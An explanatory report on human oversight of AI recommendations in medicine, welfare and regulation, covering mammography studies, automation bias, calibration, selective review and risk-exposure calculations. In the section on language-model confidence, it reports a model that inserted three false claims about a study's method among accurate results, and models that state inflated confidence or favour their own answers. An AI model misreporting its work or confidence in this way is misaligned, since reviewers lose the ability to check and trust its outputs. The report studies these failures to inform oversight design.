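# Human Oversight of AI Outputs Treated as Recommendations in High-Stakes Decisions

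## What it means to treat an AI output as a recommendation

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch what an AI system produces and giving them the power to correct or stop it. In medicine, courts, welfare offices, banks and police forces, the organisation usually describes the system's output as a recommendation, or calls the system "decision support", and requires a member of staff to look at the output before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers and AI vendors rely on this arrangement largely because they assume that a person who looks will notice what is wrong.

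### A flagged mammogram

The steps are easy to see in German breast cancer screening, where two radiologists independently read each woman's four X-ray images. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose to read the images in a viewer with AI software from the company Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read that way.

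The software computes a score between 0 and 1 for each examination. If the score passes a high threshold but the radiologist has judged the scan unsuspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspect region. The radiologist looks again and accepts or rejects the alert. If the radiologist accepts it, the scan goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist discuss it. The clinic recalls the woman for ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other tests, and perhaps a biopsy, only if the conference still considers the scan suspicious.

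In total, 3,959 examinations passed the threshold. In many, the radiologist had already marked the scan as suspicious, so the alert appeared in only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the other 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts had also flagged cancers, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up.

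A *recommendation* is an AI output, such as the alert, that has no effect until a person with authority adopts it. The *decision* is the act that changes someone's situation, such as the recall in this case, or a denial of benefits, an arrest or a loan in others. An *unvalidated output* is one that nobody has yet checked, for the case at hand, against evidence independent of the model. The alert is unvalidated until the radiologist looks again.

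Independence is the hardest part of that last definition to meet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, argues that designers of oversight should first ask what a judgment has to be compared against, and whether that is in the system's own records or must be found elsewhere. It points out that some errors in a document are almost impossible to spot without opening the cited court judgment or paper. In the German programme, the evidence grows more independent at each step. The radiologist judges the same images separately, the recall provides new images, and a biopsy provides tissue. Even a calibrated confidence score (one whose 90% cases turn out right about 90% of the time) adds no independent evidence, because it comes from the model whose output is in doubt.

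The Vara software also produces an output that fits the definition of a recommendation less well. It tagged 59% of the scans "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. They still had to read every scan, so the tag formally decided nothing. But advice to do nothing can take effect without anyone adopting it, because the reader looks less carefully. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with the tag and 30 seconds for scans the software did not classify. Part of that gap must come from the images themselves, since a plainly healthy breast takes less time to read, but the study's data cannot show how much.

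### Testing a system and checking an output

Vara set its thresholds on earlier German screening data before any radiologist saw an alert. This is *system validation*, which tests a model's average performance before use. People can easily mistake it for a check on the specific output a reviewer is looking at, and a large British study shows how much the two can differ.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the past scans of 115,973 women from five National Health Service screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. The model is well tested by the usual standards of the field. However, it flagged 6.5% of the women, and only about one in seven of those flagged had cancer.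 The human reader's flags were correct no more often. A hospital cannot determine from these averages which of the flagged women have cancer.

The average can also become outdated. When Kelly and colleagues installed the system at 12 London sites, where it read new scans without influencing anyone's care, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold on data from 2016, but these women were screened in 2023. The threshold had to be changed after about two weeks.

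*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI-generated report of one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer tracking the model's behaviour over many patients and retraining it when it drifts. Different people do these two jobs, and neither can replace the other. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time is badly placed to notice that the flag rate has doubled, and a developer working from aggregate figures cannot check an individual patient's report.

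Organisations confuse testing a system with reviewing its individual outputs. They are tempted to approve outputs without proper review when test results are good, and to test less thoroughly when a reviewer is in place. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may put off thorough testing because they expect human checks to catch any problems, although flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that trained users miss.

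### From supplying information to acting alone

Requiring approval is one of several designs. The most cautious design only supplies information. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool for head CT scans that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, while the clinician interprets the images and chooses the treatment. The second design makes a recommendation that a person must approve, like the German alert. The third acts unless a person objects, and the fourth acts alone.

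The idea of such a ladder comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human operator does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the operator approves. One level higher, it acts unless the operator stops it in time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the operator. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the single ladder into four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be more automated on one ladder than on another. The CT tool, for example, automates much of the analysis but none of the choice. Current writing tends to use coarser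 terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual ones: a person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

A reviewer who does nothing holds up the process if the system needs approval to act, but lets the action through if the system acts unless someone objects. The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 acted unless its safety driver intervened, and the driver was watching a television show on a phone. Requiring approval is the stronger design, but it loses this advantage when a reviewer clicks "accept" on everything.

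One product can also occupy several rungs at once. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. The software highlighted suspicious findings for radiologists to judge, and these were recommendations. It also sorted the scans into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would, as The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* explains. This sorting was closer to a decision about how much human attention a woman's scan would get.

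According to lecture slides from NASA, the higher the degree of automation, the greater the benefits when it performs correctly and the greater the problems when it fails.

### The reviewer's four jobs

Organisations seldom write down what the human reviewer is supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) catalogues the possible roles, and four of them matter most when the output is a recommendation. The reviewer should catch the system's errors. The reviewer should also add context the model lacks, such as a welfare applicant's hardship that no document records. Someone should be legally responsible for the result, or at least be named as responsible. And the person affected should be able to appeal to a human who can treat them as an individual.

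A "human in the loop" often does not fill all four of the roles people assume: catching errors, hearing appeals, talking to the person affected and being responsible for the decision. A radiologist who dismisses a false alert has caught an error, but the patient may never learn that there was anything to appeal. It does more damage when the human meets the person affected but can do little to correct errors. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers met the jobseekers and had the formal power to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Jobseekers had someone to talk to and the office had someone to hold responsible,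 but the adviser could do little about a wrong category.

Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. It classifies the technical set-ups called "human in the loop", finds that many of their failures are outside the human's control, and asks lawmakers to stop scapegoating the people in them. A harsher reading is that the arrangement works exactly as intended. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the charge that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The Polish evidence fits either reading, since a manager who forbids overrides may be protecting the office from scrutiny or just trying to clear the queue.

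### Automation bias and its opposite

Even a reviewer with time and authority may miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1990s. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

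Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

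The aid was right 94% of the time and the students estimated about 82%, so overestimating its accuracy cannot explain the bias. Despite the bias, students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for students without it. The aid was therefore worth having, at least when every event counted the same, but it might not have been if one missed event had meant a crash. The participants were undergraduates at a screen with nothing at stake, so the percentages will not apply to a hospital or a court.

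Such numbers also leave it unclear why reviewers go wrong. They may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Making them look would help only in the first case.

The EDPS says that when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

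Under-reliance on automation gets less attention than over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review, called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse", as when a radiologist dismisses a correct alert. Because people can err in either direction, a count of *overrides*, the cases in which a person rejects or changes a recommendation, is a poor measure of the quality of a review. German radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, which could reflect careful judgment or stubbornness until follow-up results are available. A better measure is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, though it needs to be paired with the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. In Skitka's experiment, the catch rate was about a third.

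Designers can counter automation bias or make use of it, and the German software does both. Its alert appears only after the radiologist has made a decision, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits the bias. They acknowledge that the "normal" tag may exploit it, because radiologists who have seen the tag are less likely to recall a healthy woman. The tag may also make radiologists less likely to spot a cancer that the software missed.

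Whether a recommendation design suits a given use therefore depends on whether it is justified given the risk exposure (the loss that follows if people act on wrong outputs), whether reviewers deliver what the design promises, and how much of a burden the check imposes. Part of what the design promises is that reviewers are free to reach a different result, which is also a criterion in legal tests. The German figures give some idea of the burden. Radiologists read 154,891 scans that the software had tagged normal, recalled 1,905 of the women, and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, later calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers but still found more cancers than screening without AI, while recalling 15% fewer women.

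## Why a calibrated confidence score does not validate an output

If radiologists stopped reading the scans that the German software tags "normal", the software's score would determine which women's images a person looks at. Many AI systems attach a similar score to each output, and a busy organisation may accept high-scoring outputs without checking them. A *calibrated* score matches how often outputs turn out right across a large group, but it doesn't establish whether the particular output a reviewer is considering is right. Skipping the check is nevertheless most attractive when the score is calibrated.

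### What calibration measures

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a fraction p of the outputs with score p are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = p) = p.

Real scores always miss by some amount. Researchers usually report the miss as the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the outputs into bands by score, often ten bands of equal width, and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct outputs. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

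ECE = sum over all bands of (outputs in the band ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a model produces 2,000 outputs, half with a confidence score of 0.9 and half with a score of 0.7. If 900 of the first thousand are right, the gap between score and accuracy is zero for that group. If 600 of the second thousand are right, the gap is 0.1, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.05.

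The result depends partly on how many bands the researchers choose. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one given with 0.5 confidence adds 0.25.

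A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for judging a single case. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but that score can't be used to tell which answers are right.

### What the average hides

Suppose a welfare office's system gives 1,000 applications a confidence score of 0.9, and 100 of those outputs are wrong. The score is calibrated because 90% of the outputs are correct. Suppose also that 200 of the applicants are self-employed, and that 80 of the 100 errors are in their cases. The error rate is then 40% for self-employed applicants and 2.5% for the other 800. The expected calibration error (ECE) is still zero because it compares the score with the accuracy across all 1,000 applications. When an official sees 0.9 on a self-employed applicant's file, the output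 has a 60% chance of being right.

Scores of 0.6 for the self-employed and 0.975 for everyone else would also be calibrated, and they would be more useful. They would lower the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.07. But someone first has to discover that the self-employed need a different score. A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a list. It would expose this problem if the list included the self-employed and the test data contained enough of them. But no list covers every combination of circumstances, and an applicant with an unusual history may belong to a group too small to test.

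Calibration also holds only while new cases resemble the test cases. Suppose developers calibrate a diagnostic model at a specialist hospital where half the patients have the disease, and a clinic then uses it on the general public, where one person in 11 has it. If nothing else changes, Bayes' rule implies that the software will still display 0.9 for positive results that are right only about 47% of the time. The clinic can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients, but other changes, such as a new scanner or a new application form, are harder to measure.

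Also, a model's score can reflect only the data the model received, and the reviewer may have more. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) use a mathematical model that separates facts that both the AI and the person have from those only the person has. They describe these extra facts as one of the main reasons to assist a person instead of automating the decision. A caseworker who knows that an applicant spent March in hospital can reasonably reject an output that treats a missed March appointment as a refusal to cooperate, even if its score is 0.95.

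A confidence score does not measure how much harm a mistake would cause. A 10% chance of error may be acceptable for a reminder letter but intolerable for an arrest, so organisations that use score thresholds need to set them according to the possible harm.

An output is a recommendation if a person must adopt it before anything happens and a decision if the software acts on it directly, whether its confidence score is 0.51 or 0.99. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, treat confidence and the authority to act separately in a checklist for companies that build hiring software under the EU's AI Act. They list calibration across groups of applicants as evidence about how the software scores people, and they ask separately what recruiters need in order to interpret a score and perhaps override it. In the hiring process they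 describe, human resources staff make the final choice however good the calibration is.

### How well language models state their confidence

A mammography classifier derives its output from its confidence score. A language model's score is often just more text, generated when a user asks how sure the model is on a scale from 0 to 100. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that human writing teaches a model to sound as sure or unsure as people do, but gives it no record of how accurate those people turned out to be.

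Some evidence from inside the models supports this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified two patterns in the models' internal activity, one that tracks whether an answer is accurate and one that tracks the confidence the model states. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. The models therefore contained usable information about their own accuracy that barely affected their stated confidence. Calibration improved a good deal when the researchers adjusted the activity so that stated confidence followed the accuracy signal, but a hospital that buys access to a closed model cannot make this adjustment itself.

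*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models before and after *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Based on the probabilities the models assigned to each option in a multiple-choice test, their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.04 and 0.10 before tuning. After tuning, and in the usual chat format, it was between 0.11 and 0.42, although the models answered more questions correctly. The researchers then showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, presenting the identical answer as the model's own in half the trials and as the user's in the other half. The models were more confident in "their own" answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Their confidence scores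 therefore reflected who appeared to have written an answer, as well as any judgment of whether it was right.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that fairly small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, express near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Larger models do better, but unevenly. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place on a particular day could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always reports 25%, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. These five are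 better evidence that a model can answer reasonably well and still give misleading scores than the comparison ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise. They point out that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimals.

Multiple-choice questions are also far from the work that most reviewers sign off. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six newer models 41 questions about invented financial documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes, three times each. The models worked with a clean folder, which held only the files needed for the answer, and with a full one, which also held irrelevant files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically gave a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time in both conditions. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better.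 When its confidence was 90% or more, it was right 95% of the time with the clean folder and 89% with the full one, while its average stated confidence stayed around 94%. That drop in accuracy is what one would expect when a calibrated model faces unfamiliar conditions, but it could also be chance, since the full folder produced only 81 such answers.

While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Fable 5's help, the model produced accurate tables of results and, in the same exchange and the same tone, three false claims about how the study worked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the source files. A single score for the whole answer could not have shown which statements were false. Sánchez therefore wants a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the exact passage behind it, so that a reviewer can check the claim against evidence independent of the model.

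One widely used measure of how models handle uncertainty involves no confidence score at all. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting. Readers could easily take this to mean that 59% of its answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the actual formula:

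hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

One error rate divides a model's wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers and the questions it declined, so correct answers are left out. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 has a rate of 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, although only 24 of its 84 answers were wrong. The rate would be the same whether the model gave those 24 answers a confidence of 2%, which would correctly mark them as guesses, or 98%, which would be badly miscalibrated. It measures how often a model answers instead of abstaining when it cannot answer correctly.

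A model can therefore have a low rate while knowing very little. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates on the test, about 4%, but the next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Comparisons over time also need care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the firm removed the easiest questions in October, so the 59% does not show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more.

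The rate still matters because a reviewer can see an abstention and step in, whereas a guess looks like any other answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the guessing partly to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, since a guess sometimes earns a point on them and "I don't know" never does.

### When a calibrated score misleads a careful person

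Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that combining a perfectly calibrated confidence score with a sensible person's own judgment can fail, even if that person's own confidence is also informative.

The proof makes only a modest assumption about rationality, that more confidence should never turn a yes into a no. For example, if a doctor would treat a patient when the doctor's own confidence and the AI's are both 0.7, the doctor should also treat when both are 0.8. The theorem states that in infinitely many situations, every strategy that obeys this rule does worse than the best possible strategy.

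A made-up example shows how this happens. For each of 400 patients, a doctor forms a first opinion on whether a treatment will help and then sees the AI's score. Each cell of the table covers 100 patients and shows how many of them the treatment would help.

| | AI score 0.4 | AI score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor confident | 20 | 90 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the treatment helps 80 of the 200 patients with a score of 0.4 and 120 of the 200 with a score of 0.6. The doctor's opinion is informative too, since the treatment helps 55% of the patients about whom the doctor is confident and 45% of the others. The best strategy is to treat patients with the higher score when the doctor is confident, which helps 90 of them, and patients with the lower score when the doctor is doubtful, which helps 60. This gives the right result for 300 of the 400 patients,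 but no sensible doctor would respond to doubt by treating the patients with the lower score. A doctor who takes a higher score as better news can do no better than to treat only when confident and the score is 0.6, which gives the right result for 280.

The AI's score is right on average across all cases, but wrong on average within each group of cases where the doctor holds the same opinion. This can happen when the doctor's opinion depends on facts the AI does not have.

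Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose an additional requirement, which they call *human alignment*. When the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both go up, the true chance of a positive outcome must not go down. If the score meets this condition exactly, some strategy that obeys the rule is also the best one. If it violates the condition by at most a small amount α, the loss is at most proportional to α. A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the doctor would record an opinion first, and the AI would then show 0.6 or 0.3 to a doubtful doctor and 0.2 or 0.9 to a confident one. This requires a record of many earlier opinions and outcomes, which a hospital may have to collect again when its staff changes.

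The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The 2023 paper looked for it in existing data on 471 Americans who did four tasks with AI advice, such as dating paintings and recognising cities. All four confidence scores violated the alignment condition at least once. The city task came closest to meeting it, with one violation, and was the only task in which people with advice did better than the AI alone. However, city photographs differ from paintings in many other ways, and the paper advises caution.

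A later experiment changed only the AI's alignment. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card from a pile of 65 in a game. Players saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's estimate and could then change their minds. The AI was perfectly calibrated for each of the three main groups. In the misaligned group, the researchers showed players too few red cards when the AI's estimate of red was too low for that pile, and too many when it was too high, so the players' impressions misled them. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Recalibrating the AI to the players' confidence recovered only about 2 points. Poor alignment can therefore make decisions considerably worse,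 at least in a card game, and recalibration has so far helped only a little.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Many engineers would reply that the score can be used to choose which outputs a reviewer sees, even if the reviewer never sees the score. This is the best argument for giving confidence a formal role, and Hu and colleagues want developers to make calibration a main goal of training partly so that AI agents can tell when to act, defer or seek help.

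In *selective prediction*, the organisation picks a threshold, accepts outputs that score above it and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases with a calibrated score: 7,000 at 0.99, 2,000 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.6. These groups contain 70, 200 and 400 errors respectively. With a threshold of 0.95, people review 3,000 cases, which contain 600 of the 670 errors. Reviewers have more than three times as long per case as they would if they checked everything. They also find an error in one case in five instead of one in fifteen, which gives them a better reason to stay alert.

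*Learning to defer* also accounts for the person's strengths. Developers train a routing rule on past cases that both the model and people judged, so that each new case goes to whichever is more likely to get it right. A case with a score of 0.7 can stay with the model if people get only 60% of such cases right. A case with a score of 0.95 can still go to a specialist who almost never gets that kind of case wrong. The method depends on good records of how people performed.

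Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that if a decision rests on the AI's score alone and the score is calibrated, acting when the score is above a suitable threshold is the best policy for a broad class of goals. This theoretical result does not cover cases in which a reviewer has information that was unavailable to the model.

Confident errors are the main weakness of reviewing only low-confidence outputs. Even in the ideal example, 70 errors pass without review. In the welfare office, a threshold of 0.85 would exempt all 1,000 applications from review, including the 200 with a 40% error rate. Overconfident models make this worse. Across the six models that Sánchez tested in the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, so a company that reviewed only answers below 80 would have missed them. The share fell to about 50% under a revised scoring that accepted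 correct answers in unexpected formats.

The share of errors that selective review catches varies greatly between models. Suppose the company reviewed every answer with a confidence below 90. By Sánchez's original scoring, it would check 37 of Fable 5's 118 answers in the full folder and find 14 of the 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would check 5 of 123 answers and find 4 of the 26 errors. The company might take the light workload as a good sign, even though 22 errors would go unreviewed. Both models have successors, so these results are weak evidence about current products, but a buyer can run the same calculation on its own cases before relying on a threshold.

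A second model is a weaker check for confident errors than it seems, because both models may fail on the same questions. The six models in Sánchez's test tended to do this. The average correlation between their failures was 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 under the revised scoring. A correlation of zero would mean the failures were unrelated.

When the data shift, the confidence score can become unreliable, but it still determines which outputs people review. If the model handles a new kind of application badly but gives its outputs high scores, nobody reviews those cases. The organisation also can't tell whether high scores are still accurate, because it collects human judgments only on low-scoring outputs. To find out, it has to have people review a random sample of high-scoring outputs that is large enough to include rare groups and rare errors.

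## Using risk exposure to set how much authority an output gets

An organisation has to estimate its risk exposure before it can match its checks to the possible harm. It can then use the estimate to decide whether the AI may only advise, may act unless someone objects, or may act alone.

### Working out the exposure

A welfare office's system might recommend stopping some claimants' payments. If a recommendation is wrong and the office acts on it, a family may miss a month's rent or lose its home. Risk exposure also depends on the number of cases. An error rate of 2% produces two wrong results a year in an office with 100 claims and 2,000 in an office with 100,000.

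The office also has to ask whether it can undo a mistake and whether anyone would notice in time. These belong together, because nobody can correct a mistake they haven't found. If H is the harm when the mistake stands, R is the cost of putting it right, and d is the chance that someone notices in time, the expected loss from one wrong result is

L = (1 − d) × H + d × R

Suppose an eviction costs $20,000, paying the benefits late costs $1,250 in hardship and staff time, and 80% of wrongly treated claimants complain in time to avoid eviction. Then L is $5,000. If the office's letters are so confusing that only half complain in time, L rises to about $10,600. The office can therefore reduce its exposure by writing clearer letters, even if it reviews no outputs.

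Whether errors occur one at a time or all together also matters, but the simplest calculation of risk exposure leaves this out.

### When reviewing a case pays

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and c the catch rate. Let o be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, and r the cost of reviewing one case.

Review saves L when the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, so its expected benefit per case is e·c·L. It causes a loss of L when the output is right and the reviewer overrides it anyway, which costs (1 − e)·o·L on average. The reviewer's time costs r in every case. Reviewing a case pays if

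e·c·L > (1 − e)·o·L + r

Suppose the office has 10,000 cases a year, with e = 2%, c = 60%, o = 1%, L = $5,000 and r = $15. Suppose also that the 20% of cases it rates riskiest contain 80% of the errors.

| | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 200 | 80 | 104 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 98 | 18 |
| Cost of reviewing | $0 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
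| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $1,040,000 | $642,000 |
| Total cost if c is only 25% | $1,000,000 | $1,390,000 | $922,000 |

Reviewing every output costs slightly more than reviewing none, because the average review costs $64 and brings a benefit of $60. Most of the $64 comes from reviewers overriding correct outputs. In the riskiest fifth of cases, where 8% of outputs are wrong, the benefit is $240 and the cost is $61. In the remaining cases, where only 0.5% are wrong, the benefit is $15 and the cost is about $65.

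Even very high stakes don't always justify a human check, though people often assume they do. In the formula, L applies both to the errors reviewers remove and to those they introduce. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing everything is worth the cost once L exceeds about $6,800. At 25%, it never is, however large L is, because reviewers remove 50 errors and introduce 98. A catch rate that low is plausible, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation caught only about a third of the wrong instructions.

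These results assume that reviewers are equally good at risky and routine cases, that they replace any error they catch with the right result, that errors occur independently, and, most importantly, that both kinds of error cost the same. If a wrongful override cost only $500, say because it briefly delayed a decision, reviewing everything would cost $599,000, far less than no review. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth would still be slightly cheaper, at about $559,000.

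### What the average hides

The formula uses only the average error rate, so it treats two very different systems alike. In the first, each of the 10,000 cases a year has an independent 2% chance of error, and nearly every year has between 160 and 240 errors. The second handles 200 cases a week for 50 weeks and normally makes no errors, but each week there is a 2% chance that a bad software update makes every output wrong. It also averages 200 errors a year, but about 36% of years have none and 26% have 400 or more.

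Each error can also do more damage when many errors share a cause. An office that usually corrects four mistakes a week may be unable to handle 200 at once, so families whose complaints would normally succeed in time lose their homes. In the terms used above, d falls and L rises.

But a shared fault makes review more valuable, because catching one error can expose all the others. Suppose staff check ten random cases a week and catch only 25% of errors. In a bad week they would still have a 94% chance of catching at least one, and the office could then stop the system and redo that week's cases. At the rates used above, these checks would cost about $32,000 a year, including wrongful overrides, and could prevent most of an average loss of $1 million. They would also cause a false alarm in about one normal week out of ten.

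This only works if reviewers can see the fault. If the update drops a page from every claimant's file, reviewers get the same incomplete file and may approve everything. Some warning signs, as Gaube and colleagues point out, appear only in aggregate, such as a sudden jump in the share of claims the system recommends stopping. An office worried about shared faults therefore needs somebody to watch the totals as well as people to check cases.

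Irreversible harm is another reason to be wary of the average. In the example, reviewing every output costs $40,000 a year more than reviewing none, but it reduces the number of wrong outputs that take effect from 200 to 80. If those outputs lead to evictions, but a claimant can appeal a wrongful override, the office could reasonably spend the $40,000. Review before an output takes effect can also prevent harm that later sampling would find too late, such as a family losing its home.

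The organisation that does the calculation may also leave out other people's losses. A wrongly refused claimant may lose $5,000, while the office spends only $300 handling the complaint. If the office uses $300 as L, even the riskiest fifth fails the test, since a review is worth about $14 and costs about $18. If it counts the claimant's loss, the same review is worth $240. This is a good argument for letting someone other than the deployer set L, or for requiring review by law.

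### Grids of influence and consequence

Two published schemes use ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of dollar amounts. One is a January 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* separately rates *model influence*, which is how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. For decision consequence, the FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability. The two ratings together give the "model risk", which rises when either rating rises.

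In the FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead. The model risk is high because influence and consequence are both high. The model alone determines who goes home, and someone sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

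In the other example, AI inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that each contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. The rating falls because the manufacturer has evidence independent of the model. By the same logic, adding a human reviewer should lower the rating only if the reviewer has independent evidence and uses it.

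The FDA uses the rating to decide how much evidence a company should provide about its model, with stricter performance criteria for riskier uses. It does not use the rating to decide who makes the final decision. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still lists the guidance as a draft, and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version among the 2026 entries, which run to 20 October. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

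Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use nearly the same two ratings as the FDA, drawing on its draft and on an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. Unlike the FDA, they link the result to a form of oversight.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
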